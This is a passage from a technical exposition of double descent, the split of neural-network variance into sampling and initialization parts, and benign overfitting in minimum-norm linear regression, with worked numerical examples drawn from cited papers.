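The limit holds for almost every training set as well as on average, and simulations with 200 examples match it closely. Below the threshold, the limit also holds for correlated features, because recombining the features does not change what least squares predicts.

Past the threshold, the shape of the risk curve depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = r²/σ². If the SNR is 1 or less, the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every size, and its risk falls toward r² from above. For example, with r² = σ² = 1 and γ = 2, its risk is 1.5, compared with 1 for predicting zero. If the SNR is above 1, the interpolator beats predicting zero once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1). Its risk reaches a local minimum at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1) and then rises toward r² from below. With an SNR of 5, as in the table, predicting zero beats least squares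 for γ between about 0.83 and 1.25.

In either case, risk in this setting is lowest below the threshold, where a model with few parameters relative to n has no bias and little variance. In the second descent, risk falls from its peak but does not go below that minimum.

The same curve appears in some nonlinear models. Hastie and colleagues passed random d-dimensional inputs through one layer of random weights and a nonlinear function, then used the p outputs as features in minimum-norm least squares. When the nonlinear function has no linear component, the risk in the limit is the same as for p independent features, even when d is much smaller than p. The ratio that matters is therefore parameters to examples, whatever the input dimension. They caution that these features are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network usually learns its features from the data, which could change the behavior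 considerably.

### When the lowest risk lies past the threshold

So far, the model has contained every feature that affects the label. In practice a small model usually leaves some out. Hastie and colleagues call this the misspecified case and let the model's features carry a fraction κ of the signal r². The missing features are independent of the included ones, so to the model their effect on the label looks like extra noise with variance r²(1 − κ). The excess risk over σ² is then

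r²(1 − κ) + [r²(1 − κ) + σ²]γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + [r²(1 − κ) + σ²]/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

Adding features now has a further benefit on both sides of the threshold, since it moves signal out of the noise and into the model. To see how much this matters, they set the missing fraction 1 − κ to (1 + γ)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means that the early features capture more of the signal. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, as before, the formulas give these minima:

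| a | Signal missing at γ = 1 | Lowest excess risk below the threshold | Lowest excess risk past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.00, with no features | 4.62, at γ ≈ 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 4.93, at γ ≈ 0.1 | 4.33, at γ ≈ 3.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.66, at γ ≈ 0.34 | 3.76, at γ ≈ 2.2 |

The larger model has lower risk when the signal is spread thinly over many features, because a small model then misses most of it. The differences are modest here because no model in the first two rows does much better than predicting zero. Past its minimum, the risk rises again toward 5.

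Belkin and colleagues give a case with a larger margin. They fix the number of true features at D and choose p of them at random. If the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − n − 1), the risk is lowest at p = D, below its value at any p up to n. In their example, D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Their formula gives an excess risk of 1 with no features, 1.68 with 20, 1.53 with 60 and 0.63 with all 100.

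The advantage depends on not knowing which features matter. If β_j² is proportional to 1/j² and the model adds features from strongest to weakest, excess risk is lowest, at 0.08, with about 14 features. Using all 100 still gives 0.63, because the order makes no difference once every feature is included.

Missing features can also produce a peak without label noise. Belkin and colleagues studied noise-free data on a circle, fitted with a random subset of Fourier waves, and again found infinite risk around p = n. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives the corresponding risk formulas for noisy labels. Missing features may help explain the experiments in which larger networks peaked on clean data, although the linear result does not prove this for networks.

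In another example from Hastie and colleagues, the risk keeps falling as γ grows. Every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the label depends on those variables. Adding features averages out more of the measurement noise, so the largest models do best. These data vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, unlike the evenly scaled inputs assumed elsewhere in this calculation.

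### Error at the training inputs

None of this is visible at the training inputs, where every exact fit has the same error. The 2019 preprint of the same paper, by Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, gives the excess risk at those inputs as σ² times the smaller of p/n and 1. The fifth column of the table uses this formula. At p = 90, the excess risk is 0.90 at the training inputs and 10 at new inputs.

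The difference comes from the singular values of X. In a direction where X has a small singular value s, the fit magnifies the noise by 1/s. Predicting at the training inputs means multiplying by X, which multiplies the error in that direction by s and cancels the 1/s. New inputs vary as much in that direction as in any other, so their predictions keep the magnified noise.

Curth demonstrated this by simulation, with 100 training examples, 50 relevant features and a varying number of irrelevant ones. Error at new inputs showed double descent, while error at the training inputs followed the familiar U-shape up to the threshold and then stayed flat. Curth thinks double descent was discovered late at least as much because classical statistics focused on fixed inputs as because very large models were rare. Hastie and colleagues also note that several standard tools of regression theory, including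 effective degrees of freedom, are based on error at the training inputs.

### Correlated errors

The formulas assume that the label errors are independent, which is unlikely for economic data collected over time or for students at the same school. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, show that past the threshold, correlations between the errors don't affect the expected variance, which is the average variance of the errors times a factor that depends only on the inputs. With 100 examples and 200 features, errors of variance 1 add 1.01 to the risk, whether they are independent or strongly correlated.

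The fit magnifies noise along some directions more than others. But if the inputs are Gaussian, those directions are equally likely to point anywhere relative to the noise, so on average only the noise vector's length affects the variance. The proof assumes that rotating the examples among themselves leaves the distribution of the data matrix unchanged. Independent Gaussian inputs satisfy this assumption, but inputs that drift over time do not. The theorem therefore covers time series with correlated errors only if the inputs are not correlated over time.

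Lee and Lee tested the idea on real data, using the 2018 American Community Survey to predict average log hourly wages for groups of college-educated white men in California, defined by age, degree and field of study. They fitted models with 209 to 2,182 features to 1,415 groups and added artificial noise, part of which was shared by groups in the same field. The test-error curves were almost identical no matter how much of the noise was shared, especially past the threshold. The features are zeros and ones, so the theorem does not strictly apply, and Lee and Lee drew the added noise only once. The results are still some evidence that the conclusion does not depend on exactly Gaussian inputs.

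### Contaminated data

A few extremely wrong labels are a harder case, because least squares has no built-in protection against outliers. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated 50 training examples with up to 5,000 total features, 20 of them relevant. Werner contaminated between 10% and 50% of the training examples and left the test data clean. Some runs added 100 to the labels of the contaminated examples, and others added 100 to a tenth of their input values.

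Corrupting the inputs barely changed the curves, but corrupting the labels removed the first descent, so test error rose steadily up to p = n and fell steadily after it. At large p, the minimum-norm fit had lower error than several methods designed to resist outliers, including regression with the Huber loss, which penalizes large errors less than squared loss does. When the inputs were not centered on zero, the fall was weaker, and test error after the peak stayed near its level at small p.

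Werner knows of no theory for double descent on contaminated data. But the calculation above applies to corrupted labels when the inputs are centered, independent Gaussians. Past the threshold, adding any fixed vector of errors c to the labels raises the expected risk by ‖c‖²/(p − n − 1). If five labels are each off by 100, then ‖c‖² = 50,000, which adds about 1,020 to the risk at p = 100 but about 10 at p = 5,000.

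The same formulas suggest that the large model's minimum-norm fit resists outliers in Werner's simulation because it shrinks the signal in the labels along with the errors. With 50 examples and 5,000 features, the squared bias is 99% of r², so the fit predicts values close to zero on new inputs. Always predicting zero would have an excess risk equal to the average squared length of the true vectors, which is about 20 or 47 depending on how the simulation draws them. With five corrupted labels, the interpolator's excess risk is about 10 higher than that.

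## When a neural network's variance levels off as it widens

In linear regression started from zero, the training sample is the only source of variance. Neural networks start from random weights, so their predictions vary with both the training sample and the starting weights. Width, the number of units in a layer, affects these two sources of variance differently.

### Separating the sample from the starting weights

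Let S be the training sample and O the random choices in training, mainly the starting weights. The law of total variance splits the variance of the prediction at an input x into two parts:

Var[f̂(x)] = Var_S(E_O[f̂(x) | S]) + E_S[Var_O(f̂(x) | S)]

The first term, the sampling variance, is how much the average prediction of many networks, trained on the same sample from different starting weights, varies between samples. The second term, the initialization variance, is the spread in predictions among networks trained on the same sample, averaged over samples.

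Suppose there are two equally likely training samples and two equally likely sets of starting weights. Depending on the starting weights, a network predicts 1 or 3 when trained on the first sample and 4 or 8 when trained on the second. The average predictions for the two samples, 2 and 6, have variance 4. The variances around those averages are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Adding 4 and 2.5 gives 6.5, the variance of all four predictions.

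In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) estimated initialization variance and sampling variance by retraining. At each width they trained 100 networks, one for each combination of 10 draws of the data and 10 random starts. The spread among the ten networks trained on the same data estimates the initialization variance, and the spread among the ten averages, one per draw of the data, estimates the sampling variance. Averaging over ten starts leaves a tenth of the initialization variance, so the sampling estimate is slightly too high unless corrected.

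To measure bias and total variance, they trained another 50 networks per width. They had only one real training set per task, so they imitated fresh samples by drawing examples from it with replacement. As a result, each network trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples in the full set.

### Both terms as the network widens

Neal and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. The training sets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), a subset of 100 MNIST digits, and 80 noisy points from a sine curve. They generally kept training long after the networks classified every training example correctly.

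Bias and total variance both fell with width on all five tasks. Initialization variance fell steadily once the networks were overparameterized, while sampling variance rose slowly and then leveled off, so sampling variance made up most of the variance in the widest networks. For the sine curve, the 100 functions learned at each of twelve widths, from 5 to 10,000 units, became more alike as the networks widened. The widest networks did not learn the wildly oscillating curves that textbooks show for oversized models.

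The result for 100 digits depends on how the step size is chosen. Neal and colleagues tuned it separately for each width, using a validation set. When they used a step size of 0.01 for every width, bias no longer fell steadily and a U-shaped curve appeared. They argue that tuning makes the comparison fairer because a fixed step size suits some widths better than others. Variance also declined with two optimizers that use all the training data at every step, so the random order of examples does not cause the decline.

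### An argument for flat variance

Neal and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model. Among the p parameters of a network, they suppose that only a small number of directions, d, matter for the task, and that d does not grow with the network. They then assume the following:

1. Training changes the weights only along the d relevant directions and leaves the rest of the weight vector at its starting value.
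2. Training reaches the same point along the relevant directions from every start.
3. Moving the weights a unit distance in the irrelevant directions changes the prediction by at most L.
4. The starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/p.

Under these assumptions, the starting weights affect the final prediction only through the irrelevant directions. By a standard result on Gaussian vectors, the probability that the prediction differs from its average by more than t is then at most 2exp(−Cpt²/L²), for some constant C. The initialization variance is therefore at most 2L²/(Cp), which goes to zero as p grows if L grows more slowly than √p. They also argue informally, without proving a bound, that the sampling variance stays constant if d does, because the training sample can affect the prediction only through the d learned numbers.

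Some evidence suggests that only a few directions matter in training. Neal and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of trainable directions a task needed did not depend on the size of the model. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), which studies networks that physicists use to infer the inner structure of the proton, reports that only a small subset of directions can inform training, and that their ranking by strength did not depend on network size.

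The assumption that all starting weights lead to the same learned component is harder to accept. If we swap two hidden units in the starting weights, training ends at the same network with those units swapped. The learned component can be the same for both sets of starting weights only if it does not depend on any differences between hidden units. Taken literally, the assumption excludes networks whose units learn different features.

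The assumed starting weights are also much smaller than usual. Common schemes, including the one in these experiments, set the variance of the weights to roughly one over the number of inputs to a unit. In an MNIST network with 1,000 hidden units, each hidden unit has 784 inputs and each output unit has 1,000, while p is about 795,000.

The condition on L can fail even in linear regression. The part of the starting weights that gradient descent never changes adds ‖x⊥‖²/p to the variance, where x⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to all the training inputs. If the features are independent standard normals, ‖x⊥‖² averages p − n, so this initialization variance averages 1 − n/p. With 100 examples, it is 0.5 at 200 features and 0.9 at 1,000. In this case L grows as fast as √p, and the variance rises with the number of features. If the length of the inputs stays bounded as features are added, the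 initialization variance goes to zero.

A neural network's variance at large width depends on how its weights and step sizes scale with width. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formula for the spread of predictions at infinite width, which is generally not zero. The spread remains because the untrained network's random output keeps a fixed size in that limit, and fitting the labels corrects it at the training inputs but only partly elsewhere. Under a different scaling, which lets the features of wide networks keep changing during training, *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) finds fluctuations of order 1/√N at width N, which add variance of order 1/N and raise the test loss. *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives the size of such fluctuations for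 networks with one hidden layer, so one can compute it without training many networks.

The outputs of Neal and colleagues' networks at initialization did not shrink with width either, so the variance due to initialization may level off above zero. A decline over a finite range of widths cannot rule that out.

### Training the directions that carry no signal

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) analyzes a model in which the first assumption, that training leaves irrelevant directions alone, fails. The labels depend on only a few directions of the input, and a network with one hidden layer learns them by stochastic gradient descent, seeing each example once. Demir and Doğan split each hidden unit's weights into a part along the relevant input directions and a part perpendicular to them, then tracked the perpendicular part, which cannot help predict the label.

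Each training example moves the weights of all the hidden units along the same irrelevant direction, by amounts that depend on a prediction error they share. Over many examples, this correlates the units' weights. The output is an average over the units, so independent responses to irrelevant inputs mostly cancel in a wide network, but a shared response does not. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of overlaps between the units' irrelevant weights reached about 63, compared with about 4 before training. Per unit, the variance of this shared component was about 40% of the variance of the relevant weights. Halving both the inputs and the units hardly changed its size per unit, so widening the network in step with the input does not remove it.

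In simulations with 300 inputs and 300 units, freezing the weights along irrelevant directions at their starting values lowered the test error below that of ordinary training. The relevant weights grew at about the same rate with and without freezing, so faster learning of the signal does not explain the improvement. A reduced model, with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300, did as well as the frozen one. However, freezing also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing in length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correlations. Both interventions require knowing the relevant directions in advance.

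Demir and Doğan use "variance" for how much one trained network's output changes with irrelevant parts of the input, not for changes between training runs. The two are probably related, since a network's response to those irrelevant parts depends on which examples it was trained on, but their proof does not cover retraining. The labels in their model have no noise and training uses each example only once, so the result does not directly apply to perfect fits to noisy data.

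### Variance that rises before it falls

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured total variance in larger networks. Their main experiment trained ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at widths from 2 to 64 (the standard width is 16). They split the 50,000 training images into halves and trained one network on each. Half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the total variance. They repeated this with three random splits, for a total of six networks per width. This estimate does not separate sampling variance from initialization variance.

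Bias fell steadily with width, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. The same pattern appeared in two other convolutional architectures, in one-hidden-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), and with a version of the decomposition for cross-entropy loss. Yang and colleagues use this pattern to explain why test-error curves have different shapes. If the bias is much larger than the variance, test error falls steadily, which was the usual result in their experiments. If the variance is large enough near its peak, test error shows double descent, and if the variance dominates throughout, test error rises and then falls.

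They confirmed the role of label noise by training ResNet34 on 10,000 images with 10% or 20% of the labels replaced by random classes. The noise increased the variance, and the test-error curve changed from a steady fall to double descent.

In a simple model, random starting weights alone can make the variance rise and then fall as the network widens. Yang and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, with so many training examples that the data contribute no variance. The target is a linear function xᵀθ of D inputs. A network with H ≤ D hidden units can represent only the part of θ inside a random H-dimensional subspace.

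Let ρ = H/D, with errors measured relative to the size of the signal. Averaged over all possible first layers, the network recovers ρθ, so its squared bias is (1 − ρ)². A single network loses a fraction 1 − ρ of the squared length of θ, which is its entire risk. The variance is the risk minus the squared bias, or ρ(1 − ρ).

| Hidden units per input | Squared bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
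| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance peaks when there are half as many hidden units as inputs, but the risk still falls steadily. A small ridge penalty moves the peak to a slightly smaller width.

### Reconciling the two sets of measurements

Neal and colleagues emphasize that variance falls as a network widens, while Yang and colleagues emphasize that it rises before it falls. According to Yang and colleagues, this rise and fall is also visible in the earlier paper's plots, although Neal and colleagues did not comment on it.

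How much of the hump an experiment shows depends partly on the widths tested relative to the number of examples. An MNIST network with one hidden layer has 795 weights per hidden unit. In their experiment with 100 digits, Neal and colleagues had 1,000 numbers to fit, ten outputs for each digit. Two hidden units have enough weights for that, so almost every width they tested was past the interpolation threshold. Yang and colleagues used 10,000 digits, which puts the threshold near 126 units, well inside their range of roughly 1 to 1,000.

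Label noise affects how visible the hump is in test error. Neither group added noise in its main image experiments, and test error mostly fell with width for both. The groups also trained their networks differently, with Yang and colleagues using weight decay, which lowered the variance in their tests.

The results at the largest widths are compatible, because total variance can keep falling while sampling variance stays flat if initialization variance is still shrinking. This flattening differs from linear regression with equally scaled features, where the variance due to label noise goes to zero as features are added. Widening these networks removes most of the dependence on the starting weights but leaves the dependence on the training sample.

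Adding layers has a different effect from widening. Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that deeper networks generally had lower bias and slightly higher variance. The differences in variance were only about 0.01, and test error usually fell with depth. Neal and colleagues found that variance rose roughly linearly with depth in plain fully connected networks, but those networks became hard to train beyond 20 layers. With an initialization designed to keep signals stable through many layers, variance rose slightly, and going from 25 to 200 layers raised test error by only about 0.1%.

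### The interaction behind the peak

The terms "sampling variance" and "initialization variance" can mislead when the two sources interact. Suppose the sample and the starting weights each contribute a random sign, +1 or −1, and the prediction differs from its mean by the product of the signs. For any fixed sample, this product averages to zero over the starting weights, so all the variance is counted as initialization variance. If we condition on the starting weights first, the same argument counts it all as sampling variance.

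Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid this dependence on order by using three terms:

V = V_S + V_O + V_SO

Here V_S is the variance of the prediction after averaging over starting weights, V_O is its variance after averaging over samples, and V_SO is the remaining variance, which comes from the interaction between samples and starting weights. In the example with random signs, V_S and V_O are zero and V_SO is 1. Neal and colleagues measured the variance due to initialization as V_O + V_SO, the part that averaging over starting weights would remove.

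Adlam and Pennington calculated each term for random-feature regression, whose first layer is random and untrained, in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, training examples and hidden units grow in proportion. Without a ridge penalty, V_SO becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold, while V_S, V_O and the bias stay finite, and the bias never rises with width.

If the sample's contribution is split further into inputs and label noise, one part of V_SO becomes infinite even with perfect labels, and another does so only with noisy labels. Label noise therefore makes the peak worse but isn't necessary for it. The peak probably comes from a near-zero singular value, as in linear regression, but here the singular value belongs to the matrix of hidden-unit outputs, which depends on both the inputs and the random weights. The direction in which the fit magnifies errors therefore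 changes with each pairing of data and weights, so averaging over either one cancels most of the error.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, analyzed a similar model and attributed the peak to label noise and the starting weights. Adlam and Pennington point out that this attribution depends on the order of conditioning. The order does not affect what happens when one averages several networks.

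### Averaging several networks

If we train K networks on the same data from different starting weights and average their predictions, V_O and V_SO fall by a factor of K, while V_S and the bias stay the same. The peak in random-feature models comes from V_SO, so it shrinks by the same factor. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that with infinitely many networks, test error stays constant past the threshold. They saw qualitatively similar behavior in networks trained on CIFAR-10 so that their features stayed close to their starting values.

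Averaging over starting weights has no effect on minimum-norm linear regression started from zero, because every fit is identical. *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction* (2026) reports that an equal-weight average of models of different sizes has a lower risk peak than a single model. The peak remains because the models with about as many parameters as examples have very high variance.

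Averaging K networks trained on independent samples instead divides V_S and V_SO by K. Adlam and Pennington find that, for a fixed budget, averaging over starting weights is usually better for narrow networks, and averaging over samples is usually better for wide ones, where little initialization variance remains. Their calculation assumes that each sample is new, but someone with several new samples could also train a single network on all of them.

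Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, compared ordinary training with Bayesian prediction for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions from all settings of the network's weights, giving more influence to settings that fit the data and agree with a prior distribution. They approximated this average with eight training runs per width, adding calibrated noise to every update and averaging the class probabilities from ten points in each run. With 20% of the labels replaced by random ones, ordinary training produced the usual peak in test loss as width increased, while the Bayesian average showed no pronounced peak.

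With completely random labels, the best possible prediction gives every class a probability of one tenth, which has a cross-entropy loss of log 10, or 2.303. At width 14, near the peak, networks trained in the ordinary way had an average loss of 8.659, while the Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303. Cheng and Spiegel conclude that much of the peak comes from relying on a single best-fitting network. They caution that their runs may not have sampled the Bayesian distribution accurately, although longer runs and smaller steps changed the loss by at most 0.019.

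Averaging alone cannot explain a loss that low. If 80 networks each confidently guessed a random class, their averaged prediction would have a loss of at least about 2.36. The individual sampled networks must therefore have given nearly equal probabilities to all classes, which suggests that the added noise and the prior kept them from memorizing the labels.

Cheng and Spiegel also averaged networks trained in the ordinary way, which separates the effect of averaging from that of the prior. With 20% random labels, the error rate fell steadily with width once they averaged 32 or more networks. With completely random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in test loss but did not remove it.

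## When a linear model can absorb label noise at little cost

When all features have the same scale, the minimum-norm interpolator shrinks the signal along with the noise, so its variance disappears only as its predictions approach zero. A perfect fit can predict much better when the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out which patterns of variation make this possible for any number of examples and features, including infinitely many features.

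### Assumptions and effective ranks

The covariance matrix of the inputs has eigenvectors, which are directions in input space, and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the inputs along those directions. Bartlett and colleagues assume the following:

1. Inputs and labels have mean zero, and the average label at input x is exactly xᵀβ for some true vector β.
2. The coordinates of x along the eigenvectors are independent of one another. Divided by their standard deviations, they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution.
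3. The label noise is also sub-Gaussian, and its variance is at least σ² at every input.
4. The n training inputs still span n dimensions after the removal of any one eigenvector direction, so an exact fit always exists.

Gaussian inputs with Gaussian noise satisfy all four if more than n eigenvalues are positive.

The theorem splits the eigenvalues into the k largest, the head, and the rest, the tail. Two effective ranks measure how many directions the tail really contains:

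r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

Both ranks equal the number of tail directions when all tail eigenvalues are equal, and are lower otherwise. A tail with one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 has 101 directions, but r_k is 2 and R_k is about 4, because a single direction accounts for half the tail's variance. In general, R_k is at least r_k and at most r_k².

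### The theorem

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. In words, k* is the number of leading directions one must remove before the rest have an effective rank well above the number of examples. If k* exceeds a fixed fraction of n, or if no such k exists, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the variance is, up to constant factors,

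σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

Bartlett and colleagues prove that this expression is an upper bound that holds with high probability and a lower bound on the average, so no analysis of the same estimator could give a bound of smaller order. The constants depend only on how heavy the tails of the feature distributions are, but the theorem doesn't give their values.

The first term is the classical error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the error from fitting the noise exactly, and it is small only if the tail's effective rank, R_k, is much larger than n. Since R_k cannot exceed the number of tail directions, a perfect fit can be harmless in this setting only if there are far more features than examples and most of those features vary little.

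### How the tail becomes a ridge penalty

To see where the two terms come from, rotate the coordinates so that feature i lies along the i-th eigenvector. Column i of the data matrix X is then √λᵢ zᵢ, where zᵢ is a vector of n independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix that the minimum-norm formula inverts is

XXᵀ = λ₁z₁z₁ᵀ + λ₂z₂z₂ᵀ + …

Let A be the part of this sum that comes from the tail, and let τ be the sum of the tail eigenvalues. Each zᵢzᵢᵀ averages to the identity matrix, so A averages to τ times the identity. The diagonal entries of A are the squared lengths of the training inputs' tail parts, and all are close to τ. The off-diagonal entries are the inner products between the tail parts of different inputs, and are typically of size τ/√R_k.

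Because the n² off-diagonal entries of A could add up even if each is small, Bartlett and colleagues control every eigenvalue of A. For any fixed unit vector v, vᵀAv is a weighted sum of many independent terms, so it stays near τ. They cover the unit sphere with a grid of at most 9ⁿ points and bound the deviation of vᵀAv from τ at each point. To hold at all the points at once, the bound must allow deviations of order nλₖ₊₁ + √(n(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)). Divided by τ, these two terms are n/r_k and √(n/R_k), and both are small when r_k is much larger than n. The matrix A is then nearly τ times the identity.

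Now suppose the model gives the head features some weights w, which leaves an error eᵢ on training example i. An exact fit must use the tail features to make up these errors. The shortest vector of tail weights that does so has squared length eᵀA⁻¹e, or about ‖e‖²/τ. The minimum-norm interpolator minimizes the total squared length, which is therefore about

‖w‖² + ‖e‖²/τ

Multiplying by τ gives the sum of squared errors plus τ‖w‖², the objective of ridge regression on the head features with penalty τ. The tail therefore acts as a ridge penalty. The full model has zero training error, but its weights on the head features are those of a regularized model that does not fit the noise.

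The tail weights fit the noise. If the head fits the signal, the remaining errors are roughly the label noise ε, and the weight on tail feature i is about √λᵢ zᵢᵀε/τ. At the training inputs, these weights produce Aε/τ, which is close to ε, so the model reproduces the noise in full. At a new input, feature i has variance λᵢ, so its expected squared contribution to the prediction is λᵢ² nσ²/τ². Summing over the tail gives σ²n/R_k, the second term of the variance.

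The tail part of a training input has squared length τ but is almost perpendicular to the tail part of any other input, so using it to fit label noise barely affects predictions for other inputs.

The first term comes from the head. Bartlett and colleagues show that head direction i contributes at most about σ²zᵢᵀB⁻²zᵢ/(zᵢᵀB⁻¹zᵢ)², where B is XXᵀ without its i-th term. The eigenvalue λᵢ cancels out. If B were a multiple of the identity, the ratio would be σ²/‖zᵢ‖², or about σ²/n. The other head directions make B uneven, but they affect at most k of its n dimensions, which changes the result only by a constant factor. A direction with very large variance therefore adds no more error than one with moderate variance.

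In the lower bound, direction i adds to the test error at least a constant times σ²/n if nλᵢ is larger than τ, and at least a constant times σ²nλᵢ²/τ² if it is smaller. The dividing line between head and tail, marked by k*, therefore lies where nλᵢ is about τ.

### Ten strong directions and a long tail

Suppose n = 1,000 and there are ten eigenvalues equal to 1, followed by a tail of m equal eigenvalues that sum to 10. For k below 10, r_k is at most 20, far less than n. At k = 10, both effective ranks equal m, so k* = 10 and the variance expression is σ²(0.01 + 1,000/m).

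The theorem leaves out its constants, so this expression does not predict the actual variance. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) builds on a line of work that gives a sharper approximation. Let μ be the number for which the fractions λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) add up to n, and let D be the sum of their squares. The variance is then approximately σ²D/(n − D). In the example, μ is close to τ/n = 0.01 when the tail is long.

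| Tail directions | Theorem's expression, constants left out | Sharper approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.51σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.12σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011σ² | 0.0109σ² |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0101σ² | 0.0100σ² |

With 2,000 tail directions, the expression is half the sharper value, and the theorem may not apply, because r_k is only 2n and b could be larger than 2. With a million, the two values agree closely. Adding more directions then leaves the variance near k*/n = 0.01. A statistician who knew the ten important features and ran least squares on those alone would have a variance of about 0.0101σ², so fitting a thousand noisy labels exactly adds almost nothing to the variance.

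This happens because, with a million tail directions, each training input's tail part has squared length 10, while the tail parts of two different inputs typically have an inner product of about 0.01.

### What happens to the signal

A small variance is useful only if the model also learns the true function. Bartlett and colleagues bound the squared bias by a constant times ‖β‖²λ₁ times the larger of √(r₀/n) and r₀/n. In the example r₀ = 20, so the bound is about 0.14‖β‖². They derive it from how closely the sample covariance matches the true one, without using the split into head and tail. They also prove that the risk stays large for some true vectors if r₀ is much larger than n, so the total variance of the inputs must be small relative to the number of examples.

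Tsigler and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, sharpened this part. Up to constants, the squared bias is

Σ_{i>k*} λᵢβᵢ² + (τ/n)² Σ_{i≤k*} βᵢ²/λᵢ

The first sum is all the signal in the tail, which the model fails to learn. The second comes from the built-in ridge penalty, which multiplies the weight on head feature i by nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + τ). In the example this factor is 1,000/1,010, so the model keeps 99% of each weight. If all the signal is in the ten strong directions, the squared bias is about 0.0001‖β‖², more than a thousand times smaller than the earlier bound. With a million tail directions, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 5, the excess risk is about 0.011, compared with 5 for always predicting zero.

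The tail can also be too heavy. If the million tail eigenvalues sum to 1,000 instead of 10, the built-in penalty halves every head weight, which adds a quarter of the signal's power to the test error. The variance is still below 0.01σ², so low variance alone doesn't show that a perfect fit is harmless.

An ordinary ridge penalty δ adds δ to every eigenvalue of XXᵀ, so the formulas above still apply with τ + δ in place of τ. A δ much smaller than τ makes almost no difference, while a larger one reduces the variance but increases shrinkage. In the case with 2,000 tail directions, δ = 10 doubles the total penalty and cuts the theorem's variance expression from 0.51σ² to about 0.135σ², while the squared bias in the head rises fourfold, to about 0.0004‖β‖². When the tail already causes more shrinkage than is ideal, the best explicit penalty is negative.

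Tsigler and Bartlett also dropped the assumption of independent coordinates. They require only that the inputs are sub-Gaussian and that the largest and smallest eigenvalues of A stay within a constant factor of each other after δ is added to each. This makes it possible to extend the analysis to kernel regression, where the features are not independent because they are all functions of the same few inputs.

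They illustrate the split by fitting cos(3x) to 60 noisy points on a line, using the features cos(x), cos(2x) and so on. Two features cannot represent the curve, three fit it best, and 50 overfit badly. With 2,000 equally weighted features, the model passes through every point but predicts roughly zero everywhere else. If they divide the m-th feature by m, the fit follows cos(3x) using its low-frequency features and reaches the individual noisy points through narrow spikes built from high-frequency ones.

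### Which spectra qualify

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero as n grows. These conditions are in tension because the eigenvalue tail must be heavy enough to have a large effective rank but light enough to have a small sum.

If the spectrum is infinite and stays the same as n grows, overfitting is benign only for a narrow range of decay rates. Suppose λₖ = 1/(kᵃ(ln(k + 1))ᶜ). Bartlett and colleagues prove that this spectrum is benign only if a = 1 and c > 1. When a is above 1, r_k grows only in proportion to k. The number of directions that must be removed before r_k exceeds bn is then proportional to n, so k*/n does not go to zero. When a is below 1, or a = 1 and c is at most 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum and the inputs would have infinite length. Even when a = 1 and c > 1, r_k grows like k ln k, so k*/n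 shrinks only like 1/ln n, which halves as n goes from a thousand to a million.

The cosine features fall outside this range. Dividing the m-th feature by m gives eigenvalues proportional to 1/m². If the coordinates are independent, an infinite spectrum of this shape is not benign, because the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ² at every sample size. The interpolating curve looks good in a plot with 60 points, but its excess risk may not vanish with more data.

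Finite dimensions are much more forgiving if the number of features p grows faster than n, since a finite list of eigenvalues always has a finite sum. The decay can then be slow, or stop altogether:

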